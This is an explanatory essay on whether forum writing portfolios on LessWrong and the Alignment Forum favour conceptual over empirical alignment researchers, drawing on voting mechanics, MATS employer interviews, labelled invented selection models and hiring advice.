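# Do forum writing portfolios favour conceptual over empirical alignment researchers?

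## What is a forum portfolio, and what separates conceptual from empirical research?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems, including ones far more capable than people, pursue the goals their designers intend. Many who want to work in the field have published no papers on it. Some instead show employers, funders and training programmes their writing on the websites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, or on their own blogs. A forum portfolio is the collection of posts and comments that a candidate offers as evidence of ability. Critics object that selectors who rely on such portfolios favour theorists and philosophical writers over engineers, whose strengths show in experiments and code.

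### The two forums and their voting

LessWrong is the older site. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started it in 2009 as a community blog about human rationality, which its users take to mean forming true beliefs and acting effectively on them. *LessWrong FAQ* (Ruby, 2019) attributes the site's many posts on AI to Yudkowsky's early readers, who tended to care about both rationality and AI.

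The LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 for alignment researchers. Every post there also appears on LessWrong, but only some LessWrong posts appear on the Alignment Forum. According to the forum's 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, roughly 50 to 100 members could post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Working on alignment professionally was not enough to become a member, because several existing members first had to be excited by the person's work. An outsider's post therefore appears on the Alignment Forum only after a member or an administrator has judged it worth including, which is the site's closest equivalent to journal acceptance.

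Readers vote posts up or down, and the points add up to a score called karma. A user's karma is the sum of the scores on everything they have written. The two sites keep separate scores, as *Welcome and FAQ* explains. LessWrong gives more weight to strong votes and to voters with more karma. On the scale that jimrandomh and other contributors set out, an ordinary vote counts for 1 point, or 2 once the voter has 1,000 karma. A strong vote, cast by holding the button down, counts for 1 point from a newcomer, 6 from a user with 1,000 karma, 10 from a user with 25,000, and at most 16. Four strong upvotes from users with 25,000 karma therefore raise a post's score by 40 points, as much as ordinary upvotes from 40 newcomers.

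Selectors should interpret that number carefully, because Ruby asks people to vote up what they want to see more of, not to judge whether a post is correct or its author can do research. Writers whose posts scored well also get more say over how later posts score, so if established users prefer theory, the scores will favour it. The 2021 FAQ gives some reason to suspect that they did. Its examples of top-voted posts were *What failure looks like*, *Are we in an AI overhang?* and *Embedded Agents*, all of them arguments, and the four series it recommended to beginners were also mainly conceptual. One commenter complained that the list contained nothing on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. But that page is five years old, and the field has since turned heavily towards experiments.

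### Why a newcomer would offer posts

Part of the answer is that researchers worried about catastrophic risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts. Much of their discussion took place on these sites, so a candidate could know the field well without having published in a journal.

The clearest account of how posts turned into money comes from John Wentworth, an independent researcher who lived on grants. Wentworth (2021), in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, summarised the thinking of Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong and was then also a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker. An applicant usually needed one of three things:

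- an application that itself showed a grasp of the alignment problem and a serious research strategy, which was rare;
- a reference from someone the fund's managers knew and trusted;
- visible online material that showed the same grasp and strategy, with LessWrong posts and comments as the central example.

Wentworth expected most newcomers to depend on the online material because they had no references yet, though writing posts would eventually bring them some. Once the posts were written, the application took about a day. The account concerned grants to people who set their own research agenda, and Wentworth warned that nobody at the fund had endorsed it. An employer who needs someone to maintain a large codebase is looking for different qualities.

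Still, engineers are also advised to write in public. *How to Be an AI Safety Research Engineer* says that people get jobs from posting on LessWrong, because colleagues who have read their ideas already have a sense of how they think. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, a survey by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, respondents urged candidates to publish projects, blogs, posts and comments, since employers need to know that a person can do the work and is proactive and reasonable. An engineer can need public writing even more than a theorist does. In *So You Want to Work on Technical AI Safety*, an engineer whose previous code was all private property reports later hearing that a blog post had been "fairly influential" in the hiring decision. That is one anecdote, and Ben West, who wanted to hire generalists, was sceptical of the advice in a June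 2026 comment on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*.

### Conceptual and empirical research

Conceptual research is alignment work whose main product is an argument, a definition, a theorem or a threat model (an account of how an AI system could come to do harm). A well-known example is *Embedded Agency*, a series of posts by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI. Textbook models of a rational agent place the agent outside its environment, like a person playing a video game. Garrabrant and Demski point out that a real machine is part of the world it acts on. The machine is smaller than that world, so it cannot contain a complete model of it. It can also alter its own workings, and its parts may end up pursuing different goals. These facts lead them to a set of open problems about how such an agent could reason, make decisions and build successors it can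 trust. The series reports no experiments, and its value depends on whether it identifies real problems and states them well.

Empirical research is alignment work whose main product is an experiment on AI models, with its code and data. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained a second network to break the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's language models, into millions of "features". Many of these became active for a recognisable subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers turned up the bridge feature, the model brought the bridge into unrelated answers and even described itself as the bridge. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the feature changed the behaviour. The work required a great deal of engineering, and the paper's list of contributions has a section for infrastructure and tooling.

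Both conceptual and empirical research can be technical. *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* (2024), by yams, Jones, Fitzgerald and colleagues, is a study of what employers want, published by MATS, a large fellowship that pairs early-career alignment researchers with mentors. It originally used "technical" to mean research that studies current AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a theorist, objected in the comments that theoretical mathematics is technical even without experiments, and Ryan Kidd of MATS agreed and amended the wording. This matters for the bias claim because a theorem is conceptual research but may do badly on a forum. Wentworth warns that even readers with strong technical backgrounds often skip dense mathematics. If forum portfolios unfairly help anyone, they probably help theorists who write accessible prose.

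Most good researchers do some conceptual and some empirical work. Paul Christiano wrote *What failure looks like*, an essay on how society might gradually lose control to AI. He was also the lead author of a 2017 paper whose experiments trained AI agents from people's comparisons of their behaviour, a method that companies later used to train chatbots. The two kinds of work also depend on each other. The Anthropic team needed a conjecture about how a network stores concepts before it could build anything, and someone who has described a way for AI to go wrong will eventually want to know whether any model does it.

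### What a portfolio may contain

Critics usually have the argumentative essay in mind. Its author proposes a threat model, attacks somebody else's plan or tries to define a slippery term. A reader can judge the choice of problem, the care of the reasoning and the answers to objections, but learns almost nothing about whether the author could get an experiment to run. For a conceptual researcher, though, the essay may be the whole product. In the discussion under Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders*, one researcher recalls a 2017 internship that consisted of sitting and thinking about AI safety for three months and produced a few blog posts.

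Portfolios can also include explanations of other people's work, which alignment researchers often call distillations. Evan Hubinger's overview of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, which Wentworth mentions as reading for newcomers, is partly a distillation, though Hubinger also assesses the proposals. A good distillation shows that its author understands something difficult and can explain it clearly, but not whether they have ideas of their own or can carry them out. An engineer can explain a training method as well as a theorist can explain decision theory, so any tilt towards theorists should be milder here.

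An experiment write-up is another kind of evidence, even when it appears on the same website under the same voting system. Tim Hua, while a MATS fellow, built a test of how chatbots respond to users who show signs of psychosis. In the discussion under Kidd's post, Simon Lermen, who took part in MATS twice, named Hua as someone with a quality that selectors miss when they look only at academic records, coding and machine-learning experience. Readers of such a post can see what the author chose to measure and how, and can open the code if the author has published it. The charge of bias against engineers is weakest for this kind of post, but it still partly applies, because someone has to write up the experiment and an engineer who spends a year on a team's infrastructure may have no result of their own to post.

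"A LessWrong portfolio" can thus refer to very different evidence from one candidate to the next. Wentworth advises theorists to sketch possible empirical tests of their ideas and experimenters to sketch the theory behind theirs, which would make portfolios less different. An essay written that way gives a selector at least some hint of the writer's experimental judgement.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

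People in the field often discuss these differences using terms that MATS introduced in its 2024 study, after 31 interviews with researchers, funders and heads of organisations.

Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiment. MATS names Christiano, Hubinger, Buck Shlegeris and Alex Turner as examples. Most Connectors can design and run experiments, but they use their own theoretical picture to choose among experiments and research agendas. They often take a long time to produce anything useful.

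Iterators run experiments quickly, using each result to choose the next experiment. MATS's central example is Ethan Perez, and it also lists Neel Nanda, Chris Olah and Dan Hendrycks. Early on, iterators may work on a question simply because someone told them it was useful. With experience, they can develop research taste, meaning judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

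Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but do their best work as managers and communicators, where they help others achieve more. MATS names no individuals here, but it includes itself among the organisations that Amplifiers staff.

Connectors and Iterators can't be told apart by whether they write essays or code. Nanda, an Iterator, has posted prolifically on both forums, and Christiano, a Connector, has run experiments. MATS presents the types as a rough way to describe a complicated mix of skills and says that experienced researchers often fit none of them neatly. The meaning of "Connector" has also changed. After 23 more interviews in late 2025, MATS Research described Connectors as people who create entirely new research paradigms, which is much harder than connecting theory and experiment.

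Habryka goes further and doubts that the types are real, or that they "track much of the important dimensions". He says this while arguing with Kidd over whether MATS now picks the right people, and he does not elaborate. His caution is still fair, because the types came out of interviews and MATS did not test whether researchers fall into three clusters. The types are useful for reporting what employers ask for, but they are a poor measure of bias, and it is safer to look at what people produce.

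### Three claims in one

The complaint about forum portfolios runs together three statements, each of which leans on the one before:

1. Essays show the strengths of theorists better than those of engineers.
2. Selectors give essays real weight when they decide whom to fund, admit or hire.
3. The people they choose are therefore skewed towards theory.

Essays may show theorists at their best without mattering much to hiring, if employers rely on programming tests and references and glance at a blog only afterwards. Even if selectors take essays very seriously, they might not hire a surplus of theorists, because an interview or a trial project corrects the first impression, or because few theorists apply. Employers told MATS in 2024 that they mainly wanted Iterators, which by itself makes it less plausible that they hire a surplus of theorists than that essays show theorists at their best.

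Showing that selection is skewed would require comparing the recruits with the people the same selectors would have chosen if they had known how good a researcher each candidate was. Nobody appears to have made that comparison. A count of theorists among new recruits would prove little by itself, since many theorists might have applied or a funder might have wanted theory. No study found so far even measures how well forum portfolios predict research ability, so the evidence for or against a bias is indirect: what selectors say they look at, whom they admit, and how well comparable tests predict performance in other kinds of work.

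## Why would judging essays favour theorists?

The claim about essays is the easiest of the three to examine because it does not depend on how anyone hires. Several mechanisms could make it true, some by leaving engineers with no posts to show and others by making their posts less informative. More careful reading might help with the second problem, but not the first.

### Why engineers have less to show

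A theorist's product is often the essay itself. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a 2022 guide, describes theoretical project leaders as people who do a lot of thinking and writing and perhaps a little programming. It says contributors to empirical research join a team and carry out projects others have proposed. It also mentions software engineers who build systems for networks too large for one graphics processor, or who tidy a codebase so that colleagues can run experiments faster.

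A theorist's essay therefore gives a selector a sample of the work itself, while an engineer's post only describes the work. The post may explain why the question mattered and give the results, but it will usually leave out the week the engineer spent finding out why a training run kept failing. Good engineering can even make the post shorter, because it prevents faults that the engineer might otherwise have described.

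Essays also cost little to produce, since a newcomer can write one alone on an old laptop. The guide suggests that people try out conceptual research by reading about a topic for about 50 hours and then spending another 50 trying to say something new about it. For engineers, it recommends replicating published machine-learning papers, which it expects to take a couple of hundred hours, ideally with a mentor and somebody else's code to consult. Some replications need hardly any computing power, and the easiest on the guide's list is a small network that recognises handwritten digits. But a digit recogniser will not make anyone stand out, and experiments on large models cost money. The guide notes that people can apply for grants to do replications, which helps, but applicants have to convince a funder before they have much evidence to show.

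Experienced engineers have written plenty of code, but their employers own it and colleagues wrote much of it, so they can't publish it or easily prove which parts were theirs. As a rough guide to how many people this could affect, the 2025 edition of the consultancy Arb Research's annual review of technical AI safety put the effort that goes into adjusting models' behaviour by optimising their output at more than 500 full-time jobs "in some sense". Most of the leading companies do this work in their post-training teams, which refine a model after its main training, and outsiders will rarely see the code.

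Essays, by contrast, usually have one author. Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, found that one person or a small team wrote most Alignment Forum posts, while some papers on the preprint server arXiv had 60 or more authors. If a post had one author, a selector could assume, at least before AI could write essays, that whatever was good in it came from the candidate. The fortieth author of a large paper may have done essential work, but the selector would have to ask someone what that work was.

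### What readers can judge

A reader can assess an essay's argument while reading it and comment on a premise that looks weak a few minutes later. Judging a repository takes longer because the reader has to install the code, run it and check whether the result holds under different settings. For a large experiment, they may not have the hardware.

Most people therefore judge experiments by their summaries. Two of the best-known alignment experiments of 2025 were *Subliminal Learning*, which found that one model can pass its traits to another through seemingly unrelated data, and *Emergent Misalignment*, which found that training a model on one narrow bad task can make it misbehave widely. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, lists each announcement as a four-minute read. That is long enough to learn what the researchers found, but judging the quality of the engineering requires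 the paper and the code.

Readers can judge an argument quickly and still judge it badly. The 2022 guide warns that theoretical work gets poor feedback from reality, so a researcher can go a long way in a useless direction. Faults in a program usually show up sooner. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* adds that it is hard to get deep feedback of any kind on research that appears only on a forum or preprint server. Fast reading may therefore add to the advantage that accessible prose already has over dense mathematics.

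Voting makes this worse, because people mostly vote on what they can follow. If 200 readers understand a post and half of them give it a one-point vote, it gets 100 points. A write-up that only 40 readers understand gets 40 even if they all vote for it. LessWrong's audience is also much broader than alignment research. On 2 February 2026, according to GreaterWrong, one person posted a small data study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which scored 20, and another posted an account of finally fixing their footwear, which scored 69. Two posts can't show how the site votes as a whole, though, and the footwear post may have scored higher because it was good.

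### What the forums publish

The best data on where theorists and experimenters publish only run to 2022. Kirchner and colleagues collected alignment writing up to that year and compared the two largest sources, the Alignment Forum and arXiv. They used a language model to represent the content of each title and abstract as numbers, which an algorithm used to sort the items into five clusters. The researchers then skimmed the articles and looked at who wrote most of them to choose a name for each cluster. They called one "alignment foundations", work that tries to give the field sound concepts and formal definitions. Most of this work had appeared on the Alignment Forum, whereas applied work was more common on arXiv. A few people wrote a large share of the foundations articles, and output was more unequal there than in any other cluster.

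Critics of forum portfolios would expect that pattern, but the counts depended on how the researchers searched. Their first search seemed to show alignment papers on arXiv declining. They suspected that it had missed recent papers, widened it, and found rapid growth. They also acknowledged that counting articles favours questions that are easy to write about.

Judging essays would favour theorists partly because they have had few other places to publish. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* gives two examples of work that is hard to publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. *Risks from Learned Optimization* argues that a trained model may pursue goals different from those its designers trained it for, and *Logical Induction* presents a mathematical theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved statements. The problem largely remained in March 2026, when *An Alignment Journal* announced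 plans for a journal of foundational alignment research on the grounds that existing venues serve it badly. Experimenters with good results can submit them to conferences. Counting only posts would therefore tend to favour theorists, and counting only conference papers would probably favour experimenters.

No study found so far repeats the 2022 comparison, but the field's written output has clearly changed. Arb Research's 2025 review went through every alignment paper on arXiv and every Alignment Forum post, and organised about 800 links by research agenda. Arb labelled the approach of many agendas "engineering", including monitoring a model's written reasoning and filtering harmful material out of training data. The review covers papers and blog posts but not code repositories, so it leaves out engineers who wrote nothing. Arb also acknowledges that the review mostly captures work that is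 already easy to write a paper about.

The posts with the most votes look quite different from that map. Going by titles and scores on GreaterWrong, only about five of the 50 highest-scoring LessWrong posts of 2025 report experiments on AI models. *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?* scored highest of these, with 494 points, followed by Tim Hua's study of AI-induced psychosis with 370 and *Emergent Misalignment* with 334. The top 50 for January to late May 2026 includes only two or three experiments. The highest-scoring of them, *Gemma Needs Help*, got 278 points, fewer than the 288 for a critique of an experimental paper from Anthropic.

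These lists are weaker evidence for the critics than they first appear. They rank posts on LessWrong, not the Alignment Forum. Roughly ten of the 2025 posts argue about alignment or how to research it, and most of the rest have little to do with research of either kind. They include political appeals, forecasts and advice on living, and the top post was a short story, so the ranking is a poor guide to research talent. The lists also don't show how many experiments people posted. If only one post in 20 was an experiment, five in the top 50 would mean that experiments did better than average.

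*I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma* (Kniejski, 2025) is a more direct attempt to measure readers' tastes, but it has a similar problem. Kniejski took 189 posts that appeared on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a neighbouring site about doing good effectively, and used their scores on one site to predict their scores on the other. For AI safety posts about risks and hypothetical scenarios, 100 points on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted about 151 on LessWrong, compared with about 97 for practical posts, such as job advertisements, and about 81 for news. This is weak evidence of a taste for speculation, because Kniejski put every AI safety post that was neither practical nor news into the hypothetical category, which would include reports of experiments. Kniejski also warned that a few outliers strongly influenced the results.

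### Missing posts: an invented example

A little arithmetic shows how much harm missing posts could do. The numbers here are invented, because nobody seems to know the real ones. Suppose that 50 theorists and 50 equally able engineers apply for a fellowship. Of the theorists, 60% have forum posts, and of the engineers, 15%. A selector who shortlists only people with posts will end up with about 30 theorists and 7.5 engineers:

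30 / (30 + 7.5) = 80% theorists

Even if the selector then reads every post fairly, it will make little difference, because 42 or 43 of the engineers are already out of the pool. If posting is unrelated to ability, the shortlist is shorter but no stronger. In practice, posts probably give a real selector some useful information, such as how much a person cares about alignment.

The result depends on the ratio between the two groups' posting rates. If twice as many engineers posted, the shortlist would still be two-thirds theorists. A softer rule favours theorists less. Suppose the selector fills half the places from people with posts and draws the other half from all applicants without looking at posts. Theorists would then get about 65% of the places.

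### A one-sided test: another invented example

Now suppose that everyone has written an essay, so that no evidence is missing. Each applicant has a conceptual ability C and an experimental ability E. Both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are independent, so being good at one makes a person neither more nor less likely to be good at the other. The selector gives each essay a score W:

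W = 0.8C + 0.2E + 0.566 × noise

The noise represents luck and readers' moods, and it also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weight of 0.566 was chosen only so that W has a standard deviation of 1 too, since 0.8² + 0.2² + 0.566² is almost exactly 1. These weights, like the posting rates above, are invented.

The selector takes the top 10% of applicants. On a bell curve, the top tenth averages about 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by the weights gives the recruits' average scores, which are 1.40 in conceptual ability (0.8 × 1.755) and 0.35 in experimental ability (0.2 × 1.755). A typical recruit is better than about 92% of applicants at theory and about 64% at experiments. This gap arises even though the selector has no bias against engineers and doesn't know which applicants are engineers.

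How much this matters depends on the job. In a hypothetical theory job, performance is 0.9C + 0.3E, and in a hypothetical experimental job it is 0.3C + 0.9E. A hypothetical experimental test mirrors the essay, with weights of 0.2 on C and 0.8 on E and its own separate noise. The table gives the correlation between each measure and job performance, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none.

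| Measure | Theory job | Experimental job |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Experimental test | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Both, with equal weight | 0.78 | 0.78 |

An employer with an experimental job does badly with the essay alone. Adding the test with equal weight raises the correlation from 0.44 to 0.78, but the test alone does slightly better, at 0.82. The essay still helps a little if the employer counts the test about four times as heavily, which raises the correlation to 0.84. Equal weighting is a reasonable compromise for an employer who wants both kinds of researcher and can run only one process, because it is only slightly less accurate than the best weighting for either job.

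### Poor fit or unfairness?

An essay can predict performance better in one job than in another without being unfair to anybody. In *Test Bias* (1968), the psychologist T. Anne Cleary studied how well admissions tests predicted the university grades of Black and white students. She defined a test as biased with respect to a group if it consistently overpredicts or underpredicts the performance of the group's members. The relevant bias here is underprediction, when people from one group consistently do better than their scores predicted.

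On this definition, a lower average score does not establish bias. If engineers write weaker essays and then do worse at a theory job, the essays predicted their performance accurately. A low correlation does not establish bias either. With a correlation of 0.44, the employer will make many mistakes, but they may affect all candidates equally.

The difference becomes visible if half the applicants in the invented example are theorists and half are engineers. The theorists average one standard deviation higher than the engineers in conceptual ability, and the engineers average one standard deviation higher in experimental ability. The theorists average 0.8 on the essay and the engineers 0.2. An employer with data on how such people perform fits one straight line to predict performance from essay scores, and applies it to everyone.

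In the experimental job, the engineers then do about 0.39 points better on average than the line predicts, and the theorists 0.39 points worse. That is a large error on a scale where the standard deviation within each group is about 0.95, and it is bias in Cleary's sense. In the theory job, a line fitted the same way overpredicts the engineers' performance by only about 0.06 points. The essays and their scores are identical in both cases, so the scores are biased against engineers only when used to predict experimental work.

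Adding the experimental test would cut the engineers' 0.39 to about 0.11, if the employer weights the two measures optimally. Some error remains because both measures are noisy.

The selector who shortlisted only people with posts also fails Cleary's test, by treating applicants without posts as if they would perform badly. Checking a real fellowship for either fault would require records of how theorists and engineers later performed, including people admitted despite having weak essays or none. A fellowship that gives essays a lot of weight will have admitted few such people.

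### What can be said for reading posts

Defenders of forum portfolios can reply that some experiments posted on forums do very well. *SolidGoldMagikarp*, a 2023 report on odd strings of text that made language models behave strangely, has 673 points in the all-time list on GreaterWrong, more than *The Waluigi Effect* (630) or *Simulators* (606), two of the best-known conceptual essays about language models. The December 2025 list on GreaterWrong (2025) also shows little sign of bias against experiments. Ryan Greenblatt's measurement of the maths that models can do without writing out their reasoning got 212 points, a conceptual piece on predicting AI motivations got 189, and a study of how writing about AI in the training data affects a model's alignment got 184. Voters seem willing to reward an experiment when they can see why it is interesting.

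Selectors would reduce the measurement problem by reading experiment write-ups instead of argumentative essays. Suppose that in the invented example a write-up reflects conceptual and experimental ability with a weight of 0.5 on each, and the rest is noise. Its correlation with performance in the experimental job is then 0.63, which is higher than the essay's 0.44 but still well below the dedicated test's.

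Clear writing is also part of empirical work. Experimenters have to decide what a result would mean before running anything, and later have to persuade colleagues that the result is not an accident of the set-up. Someone who cannot explain why they included a control condition may not have understood it. The 2022 guide accordingly ranks a replication of a machine-learning paper as stronger evidence of competence if the code is published, and strongest if there is also a blog post about what the person learned. Even a failed project counts for more with a post about it. In this ranking, though, the post supplements the code rather than replacing it.

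The argument about clear writing applies more to some roles than others. According to the guide, people who lead empirical projects should have strong research taste and only moderate programming skill, while those who carry the projects out should have the reverse. Writing is good evidence of the judgement a leader needs, but much weaker evidence of whether someone can keep a training system running. An employer who rejects someone with that skill for lack of essays is probably making a mistake.

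The most persuasive defence of forum portfolios is that they are open to people without credentials. In 2022, according to the guide, most people who led empirical projects had PhDs, even where employers did not require them. Applicants needed roughly one workshop paper as first author and one conference paper as third author to have a decent chance of entering a top 20 machine-learning programme. Unlike posting on LessWrong, writing those papers generally depends on finding a supervisor. The guide encourages even people without trustworthy signals of competence or a respected reference to apply for grants immediately, though it suggests that they would improve their chances by first doing an alignment project and posting it on LessWrong. Authors can also post under pseudonyms. *Simulators* appeared under the name janus, and one of the most prolific authors that Kirchner and colleagues identified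 was known only as Diffractor.

If selectors stopped reading posts and relied more on degrees, publications and personal references, outsiders would lose a way in, whether they were theorists or engineers. That way in is narrower than it looks, because unpaid writing suits people with free evenings, fluent English and some appetite for public argument. An engineer with a demanding job and small children may have none of these. That is a reason to accept other evidence alongside posts, but not to ignore a good post. A selector can look more closely at the author of a good post, and draw no conclusion when an applicant hasn't written any. In the invented fellowship, that rule would have kept all 50 engineers in the running.

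## What do employers want, and what evidence do they trust?

If employers mainly need experimenters and have better ways to recognise them, it matters little that essays favour theorists. Employers in AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment, have said for several years that they mainly need experimenters. They also say they most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a trusted colleague who has done so.

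### The shortage of engineers

In November 2021 Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, published *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* on LessWrong. Jones said that if readers could write a substantial pull request (a proposed code change that a project's maintainers review before accepting) for a major machine-learning library, the main AI safety groups wanted to interview them immediately. A few days later Jones told a mailing list for women in machine learning that this was "what all our research reduces to".

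Jones traced the shortage to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Until then, safety researchers could only predict what might go wrong with advanced AI. If GPT-3 already had some of the same problems, they could study them in a real system, and their solutions might also work on more dangerous systems later. But these experiments needed custom software with hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had learned to work on projects of that size. Jones still thought the field should never consist only of experiments.

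Jones's argument assumes that lessons from today's models will apply to much more capable ones, which some employers doubt. In a 2026 recruitment post, Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team says it expects that much of the work on current systems won't carry over to those that pose serious risks, so it relies more on conceptual arguments about future AI. The team still requires its researchers to be fairly skilled engineers, so an employer can reject Jones's assumption and want to hire much the same people.

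Jones also noticed that engineers often apply for the wrong job. Many assume that researchers invent things and engineers tidy up afterwards, so they apply for research positions, where employers judge them on their weaker skills. Anthropic drew no firm line between the two roles, but its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, still urges people with engineering backgrounds to apply as engineers. It says they will do better in the interviews and have as much influence over the company's direction as anyone else. This advice implies that the same person can look stronger or weaker depending on the test.

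Besides the pull request, Jones's informal test involved asking people for their thoughts on AI and the future and listening for a nuanced answer. One commenter objected that this would select people who speak well and sound thoughtful, which might have little to do with their work. Jones replied that the test was meant only for readers to try on themselves, and declined to discuss how Anthropic ran its interviews. An employer who did use such a question could favour articulate people even without reading their essays.

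Despite the shortage, jobs were not easy to get. Another commenter quoted a message from Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, saying that 500 people had applied for 30 places on its machine-learning course. Jones wanted people who were already great software engineers, and most of those applicants were presumably hoping to become good enough.

### The turn to language models

Demand for people who could build with language models widened in 2022. That November, Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022) extended Jones's argument to web developers, designers and product managers. Ought was itself developing language-model products.

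Theorists could still find openings in 2022. In *Early 2022 hiring round*, the Alignment Research Center, a theory organisation founded by Paul Christiano, invited applications from people with no research background. It suggested that they might be a good fit if they had ideas for solving its central problem, even ones that didn't work, or counterexamples to other people's ideas. The problem was how to get an AI model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. An applicant could have shown this ability in a forum post.

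Advice to beginners soon became less encouraging. *AGI safety career advice*, a guide from 2023, told junior researchers to assume that conceptual research was "useless until it cashes out in writing code or proving theorems". The guide still valued theory that led to a proof, but it discounted arguments that led to neither code nor a theorem, and many forum essays contain such arguments.

We have found no study that counts how many alignment researchers did conceptual or empirical work each year, so the size of the shift towards empirical work is uncertain. Its direction is less uncertain, because people who regret the shift also describe it. Resolution, a non-profit founded in 2026 by researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, says that most safety research at AI companies has collapsed into too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. Resolution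 has a reason to say this, since it is recruiting people for a different approach, but the companies' job advertisements are consistent with its claim.

### Whom employers wanted in 2024

MATS interviewed 31 people in the winter and spring of 2024. Most of the organisations they described wanted Iterators, MATS's term for fast experimenters. Safety teams at the largest AI companies had more experiments waiting than people to run them, and wanted experienced Iterators above all. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also put Iterators first. Those with 10 to 30 staff had a greater need for Amplifiers, who could manage people and projects. Academics mostly wanted Iterators too, but valued Connectors, the conceptual thinkers, more than the other employers did.

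According to one of the MATS staff behind the study, many interviewees asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. Small organisations didn't want more Connectors, since most had grown around the ideas of one who was already in charge. Someone at another organisation, when asked whether it could use one more "big ideas" person, said there were plenty of them around and their ideas often weren't very good. Most employers would still have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of influential ideas.

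MATS concluded from the number of applicants to its own and similar programmes that the field was probably attracting more inexperienced Connectors than employers and funders could use. It also observed that people seemed to gain status by presenting a complete account of how advanced AI could cause disaster, though such accounts are very hard to get right. If the forums reward that kind of writing, they may encourage beginners to develop skills that few employers will pay for. Much of the harm would then fall on the beginners, even if employers hired exactly the people they needed.

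The interviews are seriously limited as a guide to what the field needed. One commenter compared asking existing organisations how many Connectors they want to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A company that has one doesn't need another, but new companies still need founders. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about founding organisations. The interviews are therefore better evidence about vacancies in 2024 than about the value of people who might start new lines of research.

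Funders can pay people whom no organisation would hire, but those who supported independent researchers told MATS that they had plenty of talented applicants and wanted more proposals on a few established research directions, rather than many speculative new ones. In 2021 Wentworth had described grants for people with their own research strategy. By 2024 a portfolio full of original ideas may have been less useful than it was then, even to someone who only wanted a grant.

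An Anthropic employee made a different criticism in the comments, arguing that MATS had understated the importance of research engineers. The employee said that *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the study behind the model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, would have been impossible without them. The employee also said that the company's interpretability team considered managers its most important hires. MATS answered that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so a team can need a manager most urgently and still have more vacancies for Iterators. It also considered research engineers fairly similar to Iterators. Neither MATS nor the employee asked for more theorists.

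### Why employers rely on people they trust

John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in late 2025. Employers still strongly preferred Iterators in technical research. The report gives Teichman's overall impressions rather than counts, and MATS chose the organisations, so readers cannot tell from it what percentage of employers held any particular view.

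Its main finding was that employers learned far more from having worked directly with a candidate, or from a strong endorsement by a trusted colleague with an established reputation, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. Senior researchers are scarce, and each can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision, and they can tolerate few mistakes.

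The value of an endorsement depends on who gives it. Interviewees had little use for ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". They gave much more weight to a well-known safety researcher's opinion, presumably because employers could compare it with that researcher's earlier judgements. Some interviewees suggested that fellows should leave programmes with a standard evaluation from their mentor, covering their research taste, speed, communication and independence.

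Some employers show the same preference in their advertisements. Timaeus' *Research Scientist and Research Engineer roles* says that good references can "notably strengthen" an application. Forethought's 2025 advertisement, *(Senior) Research Fellow*, offered £10,000 to anyone who recommended a successful senior candidate whom the organisation would not otherwise have found. Forethought made this offer even though it wanted theorists, to study how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI.

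MATS stands to benefit from this finding, since its fellowships give candidates several months with a mentor who can later vouch for them. But it also reported the criticism that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Some employers wanted four-week trials instead, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

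MATS Research did not report how much weight employers gave forum posts. If a published paper counts for less than a colleague's recommendation, an essay probably does too, especially when the job is to run experiments. So employers probably don't often choose a theorist over a better engineer just because the theorist writes well.

Essays could still influence hiring earlier, by helping their writers meet people whose recommendations employers trust. A senior researcher who enjoys a newcomer's posts might invite the newcomer to collaborate, then recommend them for a job a year later. The employer might rely on the recommendation and never read the posts, even though they led to the collaboration. If theorists are more likely than engineers to post, they will also be more likely to get recommendations this way. A survey could test this by asking referees how they first came across the people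 they recommend, but no such survey has turned up.

The largest AI companies separate research on new safety methods from building those methods into products. According to MATS Research, they fill the second kind of role mostly with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. These engineers don't need a forum portfolio, because colleagues have seen their work. An equally good engineer at an ordinary software company has neither advantage, and a reference from a manager whom nobody in AI safety knows may not help much.

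### Finished work counts for more than ideas

Candidates without a trusted reference can still show employers something they have made. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn advises applicants to do work as close as possible to the job and put it on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Hobbhahn had applied for several AI safety jobs in 2022 without getting an offer. In 2023 Hobbhahn was hiring for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and had already run 70 to 100 interviews that year.

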